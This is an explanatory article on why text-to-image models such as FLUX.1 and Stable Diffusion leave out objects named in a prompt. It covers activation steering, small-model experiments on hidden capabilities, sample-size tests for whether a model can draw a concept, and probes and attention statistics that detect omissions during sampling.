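# Steering image generators from the inside to recover missing concepts

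## How image generators use a prompt, and how concepts go missing

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Researchers can study the internals of Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1, two well-known families of such models, because the trained networks are openly available. These models often produce convincing pictures that do not match the prompt. Given the prompt "a yellow strawberry in a blue bowl", a model may draw a strawberry on a bare table. Researchers call it concept omission when the image lacks an object or attribute that the prompt names.

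Activation steering is one way to recover the missing bowl. The network processes text and images in small units called tokens, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Steering changes some of these vectors while the network generates the image, without changing the prompt or the network's trained weights. Whether the bowl then appears depends on which vectors steering changes and when.

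### From noise to image

Sampling, the making of an image, starts from random noise and removes it step by step. FLUX.1 and the third generation of Stable Diffusion learned to do this through flow matching, a training method that joins each training image to a sample of noise by a straight line. Write x_0 for the image, x_1 for the noise and t for the noise level, which runs from 0 to 1. The points on the line are

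x_t = (1−t)x_0 + t·x_1.

(Strictly, x_0 is a compressed version of the image. A separate network, the autoencoder, shrinks pictures before training and expands the result after sampling.)

As t grows, x_t changes at the constant rate x_1 − x_0, which is the velocity. During training the network receives x_t, the noise level and a caption, and predicts the velocity; training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared error. At sampling time there is no x_0 yet. The sampler begins with pure noise at t = 1, obtains a predicted velocity v from the network, and takes a small step backwards along it:

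x_{t−Δt} = x_t − Δt·v.

The model then repeats this step. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) ran FLUX.1-dev, a released version of FLUX.1, for 30 steps.

The same prediction also gives an estimate of the finished image at any point along the way. The sampler only has to cover the whole remaining distance in one jump:

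x̂_0 = x_t − t·v.

If a single number in the image has the value 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t = 0.75, then x_t is −0.1 and the true velocity is −1.2. The calculation −0.1 − 0.75·(−1.2) = 0.8 recovers the original value. A real network is much less accurate at the start, because pure noise is compatible with every picture that fits the prompt. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), which describes Stable Diffusion 3, points out that the best prediction at t = 1 is therefore the average of those pictures. Early estimates are blurry and sharpen as t falls, but they still let a researcher look for the bowl during sampling.

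Older diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 and the larger SDXL, also go from noise to image in steps. But they mix image and noise by a different formula, and most predict the noise instead of a velocity.

Image generators form the layout first and the detail later. Duan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Picture?*, measured this on FLUX.1-dev by splitting images into five bands, from large shapes to fine texture. In each band they took the cosine (1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones) between the running estimate and the finished image. They counted only what varies between noise samples under the same prompt. The two coarsest bands reached 0.5 while t was still above 0.95, the next two while it was above 0.9, and the finest only once it was below 0.87. In one sample, a woman's pose and hat were in place when t was about 0.97, and the orb in her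 hand appeared by about 0.9. The order was the same in two other large models, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

Broad areas of light and dark show through noise that still hides every edge and texture, because averaging over many numbers reduces the noise. Esser and colleagues work out the arithmetic for an image of one uniform value c, and it also applies to a uniform patch. Each of the n numbers in the patch equals (1−t)c plus noise of size t, so c can be estimated from their average with an error of t/(1−t) · 1/√n. At t = 0.9, a single number gives an error of 9, so the network can infer almost nothing about c from it. With a patch of 2,500 numbers, the error falls to 0.18.

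A missing object therefore has to be restored early in sampling. In *Attend-and-Excite*, Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) observed that the last steps do not move objects, and they applied their correction only in the first half of sampling. Samplers take small steps while the noise is high, so the early period includes more steps than it would if the noise fell evenly. In the 30-step runs of Baek and colleagues, the noise level t had fallen only to 0.87 after ten steps and to 0.78 after fifteen.

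### How the words reach the picture

Before sampling begins, a text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. FLUX.1 has two text encoders. T5 produces a vector for each token, and CLIP produces a single vector for the whole prompt. These details come from *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025), an unofficial report that reconstructs the design from the public code because Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX.1, had not released a technical description. The image is also made of tokens, each covering a small square. A 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image has 4,096 tokens (64 × 64), while the prompt has at most 512.

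Information passes between tokens through attention. From each token's activation the network computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The query of the receiving token and the key of the sending token determine how much passes between them: the network takes their dot product and divides it by √d, where d is the length of the key, to get a score. A function called softmax converts a token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token receives the values of the others in those proportions. For all tokens at once,

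Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V.

Suppose a patch of the image has a score of 2 with "strawberry" and 0 with "bowl", ignoring other words. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so most of what the patch receives from the text is about the strawberry. If every patch has similar scores, very little information about the bowl reaches the picture.

Every layer runs many of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. Each head has its own queries, keys and values, and different heads can pick up different things. FLUX.1 has 57 layers, according to *ReFlex* (2025), and Baek and colleagues count 1,368 heads, or 24 per layer.

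Older and newer models differ in which tokens can receive information. Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 and SDXL use a U-Net, a network built largely from convolutions, and bring in the prompt through cross-attention. In cross-attention, only the image has queries, and only the text has keys and values. Information therefore flows only from the text to the image, and the text encoder's vectors stay the same throughout. Esser and colleagues replaced this arrangement with joint attention, which FLUX.1 also uses. Text and image tokens form one sequence, and each token has a query, a key and a value, so every token can draw on all the others, both text and image. The network then splits the sequence back into text and image and passes both, updated, to the next layer.

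In FLUX.1, the token for "bowl" enters the network as the same vector at every sampling step. It takes in information from the image patches layer by layer, so by the middle of the network its activation can depend on whether a bowl is taking shape. In a U-Net with cross-attention, the encoder's vector for "bowl" is the same whether or not one is forming. Baek and colleagues therefore look for signs of an omission in the text tokens, whereas earlier work had mostly examined the image side.

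Large text-to-image models also use classifier-free guidance. The sampler computes one velocity with the prompt, v_c, and one without it, v_u, then follows v_c + (g−1)(v_c − v_u). A guidance scale g above 1 exaggerates the prompt's effect. FLUX.1-dev doesn't need the second computation because its developers trained it to reproduce the guided output of a larger model, FLUX.1-Pro (*NanoFLUX*, 2026).

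### The problem since 2022

In *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Feng, He and colleagues (2022) prompted Stable Diffusion for pairs of coloured objects, and human annotators found both objects in only 34.5% of the images. In January 2023, Chefer and colleagues gave this failure to draw a requested object its best-known name, "catastrophic neglect". They traced it to cross-attention, which lets each image patch draw on any word without ensuring that every word influences at least one patch. Their remedy was to adjust the noisy image until each object's word dominated in some part of it, and this led to other attention-based repairs. The problem persists in models with joint attention. *Delta-K* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) documents it in both SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and in tests by Baek and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev drew both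 objects for 81% of simple two-object prompts but did far worse on longer lists. The prompts in these studies differ, so comparing 34.5% with 81% gives only a rough idea of progress.

### Adding a direction to an activation

Steering rests on one short equation:

h' = h + αv.

Here h is an activation, v is a direction (also called a steering vector), and α is the steering strength. The network continues with h' in place of h. Its weights don't change, so the next image is generated as usual if nothing is added.

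The direction usually comes from a comparison. For *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", and ran both through FLUX.1. They recorded the activations of the text tokens, averaged the differences over all pairs (20 pairs were enough for a concrete object) and scaled the resulting vector to length 1. Adding the vector pushes an image towards the concept, and subtracting it pushes the image away. They mostly studied subtraction, because they wanted to suppress unwanted content.

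The idea is older than joint attention. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, worked with a U-Net that generates faces. They took the difference between the activations for a smiling and an unsmiling person and added a fraction of it while the network was generating a different person, which made that person smile. They also tried random directions, which changed the picture very little at the same length as the meaningful ones and quickly ruined it at greater lengths. So a larger α cannot make up for a badly chosen direction, and α has an upper limit in practice.

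Steering can act on whole activations or on one part of attention, such as the key. Adding αv to a word's key k changes its score with a query q from q·k to q·k + α(q·v). This raises the word's score for patches whose queries point along v and leaves it unchanged for patches whose queries are at right angles to v. In the strawberry example, a shift that raises the score of "bowl" from 0 to 2 gives both words a weight of 0.5.

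A user without access to the network's interior can only change the prompt, which sometimes recovers the missing concept. *Repairing Catastrophic-Neglect in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Attention-Guided Feature Enhancement* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt with a bicycle and a donut. Stable Diffusion left out the donut, but drew it when the prompt described it as "hollow-centered". Over some 4,000 prompts, adding such descriptions by hand cut the error rate by 26.9%. Replacing a general word with a more specific one, such as "bird" with "eagle", helped about as much, but the prompt then asks for something narrower than the user had in mind. Wang and colleagues found that repeating the missing word does little and that changing its key helps more. All rewording passes through the text encoder, so it can reach only the activations that some wording produces.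 Steering doesn't have this restriction, but it can push the network into states where it no longer draws coherent pictures.

Retraining changes the model's weights, which affects its response to every later prompt. It also takes data and a lot of computing, and Konovalova and colleagues consider it prohibitively expensive for a model like FLUX.1, which has 12 billion parameters. Steering takes much less of both, and an operator can switch it on for one image and off for the next. But the operator must control the running network, which means having the weights or being the company that hosts them.

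### Three situations that look alike

An image generator can leave out an object or a colour for different reasons, and the prompt "a yellow strawberry in a blue bowl" can illustrate all of them.

If a prompt includes a strawberry and a bowl, but the picture shows a strawberry and no bowl, that is concept omission. Anyone can check for it by comparing the picture with the prompt.

Now suppose the operator of an image service wants a silver spoon in every picture of food. The spoon is an unprompted concept, meaning that the user did not mention it and steering is meant to add it. A picture without the spoon is therefore not a mistake. The prompt has no word for "spoon" whose key or activation one could strengthen, so the steering direction has to come from somewhere else. Success also needs a different test, because a picture that contains the spoon may no longer match what the user asked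 for.

The remaining case originates in training. Strawberries in photographs are nearly always red, but captions seldom mention the colour. Captions that leave out something visible in the image are called underspecified. A model trained on them gets little information that separates the fruit from its colour, so it may draw a red strawberry when the prompt asks for a yellow one. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) shows a leading model of the time making this mistake. The resulting image looks like any other case of concept omission, but the cause is different because the model may never have firmly linked the words for the concept to its appearance.

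Such gaps are common. Esser and colleagues note that human captions usually describe the main subject but leave out the background, the composition and any text in the scene. They trained two otherwise identical models, one on the original captions and one on an even mix of those and detailed captions written by another AI model. The mix raised the success rate from 41.4% to 52.5% on two-object prompts and from 6.5% to 18% on prompts about position, but lowered it slightly on plain colour prompts, from 71.5% to 68.1%. Incomplete captions therefore explain some ordinary omissions, but nearly half of the two-object prompts still failed with the better captions.

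Park and colleagues reproduced the strawberry problem on a small scale, where they could control the captions. Their model drew red and blue circles and triangles, and its training images included every combination except blue triangles. With full captions, it still learned to draw a blue triangle. The researchers then hid the word "red" in a growing share of the captions for red triangles. The model began to draw purple triangles when prompted for blue ones, and it drew red triangles when the word was hidden in every caption. Yet the model could sometimes draw a blue triangle even when ordinary prompts failed to produce one. With "red" hidden in half of the captions, ordinary prompts still failed in three of five training runs after 2,000 steps, but exaggerating the colour values in the input produced the blue triangle in all five runs after about 1,000 steps.

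## Checking whether the model can produce the concept at all

Exaggerated colour values could bring out the blue triangle only because the model had already learned enough to draw one. All steering has this limit, so if the weights can't turn noise into a bowl, no added vector will put a bowl in the picture. A failed image doesn't show whether the model lacks the ability or the prompt failed to bring it out. To tell which, researchers have trained small models on data they fully controlled.

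### Small blue circles

Park and colleagues borrow a distinction from cognitive science between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is using it in a given situation. A bilingual person who usually speaks one language is also competent in the other, but an observer may have to ask them to speak it to find out. Park and colleagues use the term "hidden capability" for an ability that a model has but that ordinary prompts don't bring out.

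They looked for one in diffusion models that draw a single circle in a 32 × 32 pixel image. They trained the models on large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each, then tested them on small blue ones. The prompts were numbers for colour and size rather than words. A small embedding network turned these numbers into a vector h, which the U-Net received as its description of the image. Classifiers that had made no mistakes on held-out images judged the colour and size of each generated circle.

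Early in training, a prompt for a small blue circle produced something close to one of the training classes. If red and blue differed strongly, for example, the models drew a large blue circle. Later, the outputs shifted quite suddenly towards the correct combination. Park and colleagues suspected that at this point the models could already draw small blue circles, even though prompts still failed to produce them. They saved copies of the models throughout training and tried two other ways of getting them to draw the circles.

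Overprompting exaggerates the input. If the training value for blue was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) in red, green and blue, the researchers entered bluer values, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). Latent intervention leaves the input alone and changes the vector that the embedding network makes from it:

h' = h + α·h_blue − β·h_large.

Here h_blue is the part of h that points in the direction of a very strong blue, and h_large is the corresponding part for size. The researchers choose α and β; with α = 2, for instance, the blue part becomes three times as large. This is the steering equation again, with one direction added and another subtracted.

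In five training runs, plain prompting reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps in some and never in others. Overprompting and latent intervention worked in every run from about 6,000 steps. The comparison favours them a little, because the researchers reported the best of five colour settings for overprompting and tried several values of α and β. But the extra attempts don't explain the timing, since neither method worked before the turn. Classifier-free guidance also helped only after the turn.

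In a further test, Park and colleagues took models from the middle of training and replaced only the embedding network with its final version. In some runs but not others, these patched models drew small blue circles about as early in training as models did with the interventions. At least in those runs, the U-Net learned to draw the circle before the embedding network learned to pass on the request.

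Prompting for a concept may never work, even after long training. Park and colleagues also trained a model on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, but withheld the images of women with hats. Prompting for a woman with a hat failed throughout 2 million training steps, mostly producing women without hats. Latent intervention did produce women with hats, with accuracy rising at around 500,000 steps. Testing the model only with prompts would have led to the wrong conclusion that it couldn't draw them.

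Missing words in the captions lengthen the delay. In the blue triangle experiment, the models needed more steps to reach 80% accuracy as more captions omitted the word "red". Overprompting also got the models to produce the triangle when half of the words were hidden.

### Searching for the vector

Park and colleagues could build their directions by hand because they knew which inputs stood for colour and size. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) used optimisation to find the vector instead. They measured success by reachability, the share of images made by a given method that contain a given combination of concepts. The same combination can therefore have a reachability of zero by prompting and a much higher one by steering.

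Their images show two overlapping shapes on a black background, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". Each shape is a circle, a triangle or a square, and the two always differ in colour. Three shapes at the back, three at the front and six ordered pairs of colours give 54 combinations. The balanced training set has 1,000 images of each. The researchers trained a small U-Net of 3.7 million parameters four times from different random starting weights and averaged the results. For each measurement they generated 100 images and had classifiers identify the shapes and colours. The classifiers were right on 96.6% of 5,400 generated images that people had labelled.

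The search for a vector needs example images of the target and a starting prompt y_s. The researchers add noise ε to an example x_0, which gives a noisy image x_t, and the network predicts the noise with the vector v added to its activations. They then adjust v to minimise

L(v) = E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y_s, v)‖².

In this formula, ε_θ is the network's prediction and E is the average over examples, noise samples and noise levels. This is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, but the weights stay fixed and only v changes. Suppose the starting prompt describes a green triangle behind a red triangle, while the examples show a blue circle behind a green square. With this prompt the network predicts poorly, and v can lower the error only by making up for what the prompt gets wrong. After adjusting v 5,000 times, the researchers add it while the model generates new images from fresh noise.

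They tried this in two places. In the prompt space, v changes the output of the text encoder. It has 512 numbers for each of ten tokens, or 5,120 in all, so it can shift each token differently. In the h-space, the vector has 8,192 numbers. This space is the bottleneck in the middle of the U-Net, where the network represents the image most compactly. Both vectors allow a much wider range of changes than a single direction that shifts every token in the same way.

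On balanced data, prompting and prompt-space steering both reached the targets more than 90% of the time, and prompt-space steering did so even when the starting prompt named other colours and shapes. Steering in the bottleneck became less accurate as more concepts had to change, and a low final loss there didn't guarantee success. Vector length was a better guide, since longer vectors were associated with lower reachability. An operator therefore has to inspect generated images before trusting an optimised vector.

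### Rare, unseen and inseparable concepts

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues then damaged the training data in controlled ways, first by making one concept scarce. The target was a red triangle behind a green square. They gradually removed images with a red shape at the back, adding others to keep the total near 54,000. Reachability declined slowly until red back shapes made up about 1% of the training images (about 540), then fell steeply. The same happened when they reduced triangles at the back, green shapes at the front or squares at the front. Below the threshold, steering deteriorated less than prompting, though the difference varied with the concept.

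With none of these images left, the model had seen the concept only in the other position, and prompting failed. But when squares never appeared at the front, prompt-space steering still produced the target in more than half of the images. This case is demanding because the shape in front covers part of the one behind, so the model had to draw a whole square after seeing only partly covered ones. The result doesn't hold for every concept, and in some cases of an unseen position every method had a success rate close to zero.

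Prompting works better when only a particular combination is new. When Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues removed just one of the 54 combinations, prompting produced it about as well as before. The model had seen each of that combination's colours and shapes in the right position in many other combinations.

Prompting failed to separate two concepts that always appeared together. In another training set, every blue shape at the back was a circle and every circle at the back was blue. Steering, especially in the prompt space, still produced both blue non-circles and non-blue circles moderately often. The researchers then added images of blue triangles and squares at the back. Reachability rose quickly for these shapes and somewhat for red and green circles at the back, which the model had still never seen. Examples of one concept without the other can apparently also help a model produce the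 second without the first.

The optimised vectors come from pictures of the target, so they carry information that the training set lacked. The ability to render a whole square must still come from the model's weights, since adding 5,120 numbers to a text encoding cannot draw anything, but the search used examples to find out how to use that ability. Park and colleagues made their directions without pictures of small blue circles, so their results are cleaner evidence of a hidden capability. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues show how much a frozen network can do when pictures of the target guide the search.

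### Why missing words do more damage than missing pictures

For the caption experiments, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues kept the images balanced and removed words from the captions. For example, a caption without the colour of the shape at the back read "a triangle behind a green square". They trained models on captions with different amounts of detail and measured reachability for ten combinations. Steering did better than prompting whenever captions left something out, but reachability fell quickly for both as captions became less detailed. Average reachability was below 0.30 for models whose captions specified fewer than two of the four concepts.

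The models generally got the captioned concepts right and chose the others almost at random. A triangle behind a green square can only be red or blue, so when the captions leave out its colour, the result is close to a coin toss. Steering improved the odds only a little. The balanced training set has 18,000 images with a red shape at the back, a third of the total. Even that many examples left the colour largely to chance when the captions didn't name it, while about 540 captioned examples had been enough to keep reachability fairly high.

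The training loss may explain this. A model lowers its error by using whatever the caption reveals about the image. If some captions mention the colour at the back, the model learns to link changes in the text encoding to changes in that colour. The link may be too weak or imprecise for an ordinary prompt, but a search can still find it and a vector can exploit it. If no caption mentions the colour, the network has to infer it from the noisy image, so during sampling the colour depends mainly on the starting noise. The model can draw a red triangle at the back and often does, but training gave the text no control over whether it does.

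This argument fits the prompt space best. A vector at the bottleneck did worse on uncaptioned concepts than the prompt-space vector, even though the bottleneck carries information about the image itself, including its colours. Perhaps one fixed vector at the bottleneck cannot suit both early and late sampling steps and also shapes in many different places. Neither research group traced the mechanism inside the network, so the explanation is only inferred from the loss and the results.

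*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) reports similar damage in a diffusion transformer, which is closer to FLUX.1 than a U-Net is. The images varied in three properties with two values each. When the researchers randomly withheld each property from the description 10% of the time during training, the model typically failed on new combinations, even if the test prompt specified all three properties. Replacing exact values with coarse labels, such as "red" for an exact hue, also made results less stable, and the two defects together did the most harm. The researchers tested only whether the models followed their descriptions, so the study doesn't show whether steering could have repaired the failures.

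Steering worked in the experiment by Park and colleagues, where half of the captions for red triangles still contained the colour word. It helped little when Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues removed the words from every caption. Its success seems to depend on whether captions ever mention the concept. Some real captions mention the colour of strawberries, so steering has a better chance of producing a yellow one than toy experiments that removed every mention would suggest.

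### Beyond coloured shapes

Both groups worked mainly with simple pictures and small models. FLUX.1 has about 3,000 times as many parameters as the U-Net of Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues, and it uses joint attention, which neither group tested. Real scenes have many more properties than two shapes on a black background, and the data can have several defects at once.

The results carried over to photographs of faces. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues trained the same small network on 16,000 CelebA images, with gender and hats as the concepts, and found that reachability again fell steeply once hats appeared in fewer than about 1% of the images. Reachability was about 50% when captions left out one of the two attributes and about 25% when they left out both, which are the rates expected from guessing.

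However, the 1% threshold cannot apply to large generators as a percentage. *Nightshade* (2023), a paper on sabotaging image generators through their training data, reports that more than 92% of the concepts in LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used training set, each appear in under 0.04% of its images. A model that needed 1% could draw almost nothing. But 0.04% of this set is 240,000 images, far more than the 540 at the threshold in the toy experiment. The number of examples may matter more than their share, and a model may also learn from pictures of similar things. The toy experiments don't settle this, because their training set was always the same size.

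Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also tried prompt-space steering on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 200 example images per concept. They chose a concept for each of the three defects:

- Scarcity: the word "beaker" appears in about 52,000 captions of a collection of more than two billion. Steering turned several unrelated pictures into transparent cylinders with measurement marks, and it barely changed pictures that already showed a beaker.
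- Missing captions: "walking" appears in over 3.45 million captions, but "walking left" in only 431. Steering towards a person walking left often had no effect, and it sometimes turned the person to the right, although none of the examples did.
- Concepts that come together: rainbows nearly always appear in colour. Steering towards a black-and-white rainbow sometimes produced a grey arc, but it also removed the rainbow, left it in colour or drew something like wood grain.

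This is roughly the order that the toy experiments predict, with the scarce concept easiest to recover, but the evidence is thin. The researchers compared 50 images per concept and published selected pairs without success rates. They also optimised each vector for only 13 steps, versus 5,000 in the toy experiments, so a longer search might have worked better for the person walking left.

Needing example images is a serious practical limit, because a concept that is scarce in a training set may be hard to find elsewhere too. For Stable Diffusion, the researchers took some examples from public collections and generated others with Stable Diffusion itself and with DALL·E, another image generator. If a model can generate its own examples, it can evidently draw the concept, so the vector only has to make it do so more often.

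Other methods also look for concepts that plain prompts miss. *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (2023) introduced SeedSelect, which uses a few reference images to choose better starting noise without changing anything inside the network. *ADAPT* (2026) describes a later method, R2F, in which a language model rewrites a rare concept as a more common one and the generator uses that extra prompt during generation. According to *ADAPT*, the language model's answers vary, which makes the images vary too. Success with any of these methods counts as evidence that the generator can produce the concept.

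### A practical test

One correct image shows that a model can draw a concept, but no number of failures proves that it can't. Failures only suggest an upper limit on how often the concept appears. If it appears in a share p of all images, the chance of missing it n times in a row is (1−p)ⁿ. After 128 failures, a share above about 2.3% is unlikely at 95% confidence, but a share of 1% is still quite possible.

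Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, derive how many samples such a test needs. Suppose there are N possible outcomes, and the tester wants to see every outcome that has a probability of at least p. The sample will include them all with a confidence of at least 1−δ if the number of images m satisfies

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1−p)).

For a bowl that is either present or absent, N is 2. With δ = 5%, the test takes 368 images if p is 1% and about 3,700 if p is 0.1%. The guarantee covers only the prompts the tester samples from and the detector that judges the images. It doesn't carry over from one object to another. When Cheng and colleagues asked image generators for between 0 and 20 copies of an object, errors differed widely between the 80 kinds of object. Even the best model had a median error of about 3.5 copies. The prompts in a test for a missing bowl should therefore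 ask for a bowl in the kind of scene where it goes missing.

A first check is to generate a few hundred images with the plain prompt. If the concept is unprompted, like the silver spoon, the operator adds it to the prompt for the test. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) shows why a few dozen images can mislead. It compares Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct images. With up to 128 tries on each of 398 prompts, the original model failed on 20 that the retrained version solved. When given 1,024 tries on each of those 20, the original model solved 10. Eight of the other ten combined a position with unusual colours, as in "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza".

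The check takes little compute at this scale. On the graphics processor that Bhatnagar used, an image took 1.75 seconds, so 128 images take less than four minutes and 1,024 take about half an hour. Looking at the images takes longer, but it matters because the automatic judges in the study rejected some correct ones. If a detector missed bowls, for example, it would seem that the model couldn't draw them even when it could.

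If no correct image appears, it may help to reword the request or test its parts separately. A model that draws green laptops and pink pizzas but never puts one object left of another has a problem with position rather than colour. Overprompting is harder with words than with numbers, since a prompt can't specify a colour bluer than "blue". The operator can instead raise the guidance scale or push the text encoding further in the direction of the concept. In a small demonstration by Park and colleagues, overprompting improved combinations of concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

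The most thorough check is to collect example images and optimise a vector with the model's weights frozen. Varied backgrounds in the examples make it easier to notice if the vector copies whole pictures instead of adding the concept. The operator then generates images from fresh noise, with and without the vector, and compares how often the target appears. Searching both in the text encoding and deeper in the network is worthwhile, because a search that fails in one place may succeed in another. Even after 1,024 failed tries, the model may have a hidden capability, since Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, reproduced most of the gains of reinforcement learning by adding fixed vectors to unchanged models.

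If the vector makes a rare success frequent, the model can draw the concept and the prompt was the obstacle. Steering is most useful in this case. Other concepts turn up fairly often by chance, but neither wording nor vectors change the rate, much like the person walking left. The model can draw these too, but the operator can't reliably prompt or steer it to do so, and generating several images and keeping a correct one may work better. If several hundred samples, new wordings and a vector search all fail to produce the concept, the operator should provisionally assume the model cannot draw it, and train the model on captioned images of it instead.

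## Detecting an omission while the image is being made

A model that can draw a bowl will still leave it out of some images when the prompt asks for one. If the omission is noticed only in the finished image, the only remedy is to start again. Objects take shape early in sampling, so a useful detector has to work with what is available then. It could examine the running estimate of the finished image, the attention weights that link image patches to the word "bowl", or the activations of the word itself.

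Of the word's activations, Baek and colleagues chose the keys because earlier work on image editing had found that the keys of text tokens influence the image most. Joint attention lets text tokens draw on the evolving image, so the key for "bowl" might differ between runs that produce a bowl and runs that don't.

### Training the probes

To find out, Baek and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a frozen model's activations to test what they encode. In its usual form, a linear probe turns a key k into a probability:

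p = 1 / (1 + e^{−(w·k + b)}).

The weights w and the number b come from training on labelled examples, and p is the estimated probability that the object is in the final image. The probe is deliberately simple. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a powerful classifier can score well by exploiting noise, even if the activations contain no relevant information.

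The examples came from images that FLUX.1-dev generated from prompts of the form "a photo of a car and a book", with objects paired at random from 80 everyday categories. Baek and colleagues recorded the key of each object's word in every attention head during sampling. If a name had several tokens, they averaged the keys. Two other models then checked the finished images. Mask2Former outlines the objects in a picture, and BLIP-VQA answers questions about it. For BLIP-VQA, an object counted as present if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.7 and as absent if the probability was below 0.3. The researchers discarded the cases in between and those where the two models disagreed. This removes many wrong labels but also half-formed and ambiguous objects, on which the probes might do worse.

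Some objects go missing more often than others. If FLUX.1-dev often left out toasters, a probe could score well just by recognising the word "toaster". The researchers therefore kept equal numbers of present and absent cases for each object, with at most 20 per object. This left 822 samples covering 71 objects, with 654 for training and 168 for testing.

The balancing does not cover the other object in the prompt. A toaster may go missing more often next to a giraffe than next to a cup, and the text encoder's vector for "toaster" depends on the words around it, so a probe could in principle predict the omission from how hard the pair is to generate, without any information about the image.

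### Where and when the signal appears

The labels describe the finished image, while the keys come from a particular moment in sampling. That causes trouble in the early steps, when even a bowl that will appear later isn't there yet. Baek and colleagues measured the mismatch by running the same checks on the running estimate x̂_0. In the early steps, only 0.409 of its labels matched those of the final image, against 0.965 in the middle steps and 1.000 in the late ones. (Agreement can fall below one half because most early estimates show no recognisable object. If all of them were empty, the figure would simply be the share of objects that never appear.)

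The late steps have correct labels but less informative keys. In a trial with probes trained on all steps, average accuracy peaked in the middle of sampling. According to the researchers, the late steps refine details, so the text tokens carry less information about whether an object is present. They therefore trained the final probes, one for each of the 1,368 heads, on keys from the middle steps only.

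In the early layers, the probes were barely better than chance, presumably because the text tokens did not yet carry enough information from the image. Accuracy rose in the middle layers, reaching 91.0% in the best head and exceeding 80% in all of the top 300. Luck can't explain this, since the best of 1,368 probes guessing at random on 168 balanced samples would be right only about 63% of the time. The poor results in the early layers also count against the worry about difficult pairs, because information about the prompt's wording is already available in those layers.

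The probabilities also change during sampling, although the prompt stays the same. In one run with the car and the book, the book became recognisable in x̂_0 at the fourth of 30 steps and the car at the fifth, while the noise level was still around 0.95. Each word's estimated probability began to rise at the same step as its object appeared. Over the whole test set, the probabilities started low for every object, then rose quickly for objects that ended up in the image and stayed much lower for the others. A low value at the start therefore doesn't indicate an omission, and an operator has to watch for a probability that fails to rise.

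There may be a fainter signal earlier. The 300 best probes averaged 83.8% on keys from the middle steps and 77.2% on keys from the early steps, which were not in their training data. Baek and colleagues give 50% as the chance level, which suggests they scored the probes against balanced labels from the final images. If so, the keys give some indication of the outcome at a stage when most estimates show nothing recognisable.

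Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has a similar signal, but only in some of its text tokens. It receives one sequence of tokens from T5 and another from CLIP, so each word of the prompt appears twice. Baek and colleagues trained separate probes for each sequence. With the T5 tokens, accuracy again peaked in the middle steps and middle layers. The signal was weaker than in FLUX.1-dev, with the best 100 of 576 heads exceeding 77%. With the CLIP tokens, accuracy was low at every step and in nearly every head, so joint attention makes an omission signal possible but doesn't guarantee one.

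### Weak attention as a warning

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the omission in the attention weights between image patches and the concept's tokens. They computed the average weight over all patches and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across patches divided by that average. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, concepts that later went missing had lower average attention than concepts that appeared, from the start of sampling to the end. Their coefficient of variation was also higher. Both differences also appeared in SDXL.

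Wang and colleagues conclude that the attention for missing concepts is weak and spatially irregular, like noise. The coefficient of variation is poor evidence of the irregularity. It measures how unequal the weights are but ignores where the patches lie, so a compact cluster of strong patches has the same coefficient as equally strong patches scattered over the picture. It also rises whenever the average weight falls and the standard deviation stays the same.

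Pictures of the attention maps are more persuasive, although the researchers chose which ones to show. In an example from Wang and colleagues, SDXL was asked for a black dog and a white dog but left out the white one, and the attention for "white dog" was scattered across the image. *Diffusion Probe* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern in FLUX.1-dev. Asked for a child surrounded by building blocks, the model drew no blocks, and at the fifth step the attention for those words was already spread thinly over the picture. When the model correctly drew a woman with bananas on her hat, the attention for each object was concentrated in one area.

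Wang and colleagues measured how well attention predicts omissions using the AUC (area under the ROC curve). This is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen missing concept as more likely to be missing than a randomly chosen present one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, attention statistics from the second sampling step had an AUC of about 0.78. For SDXL, the AUC never rose above about 0.64, so weak attention predicts individual omissions poorly in that model, even though missing concepts receive weaker attention on average.

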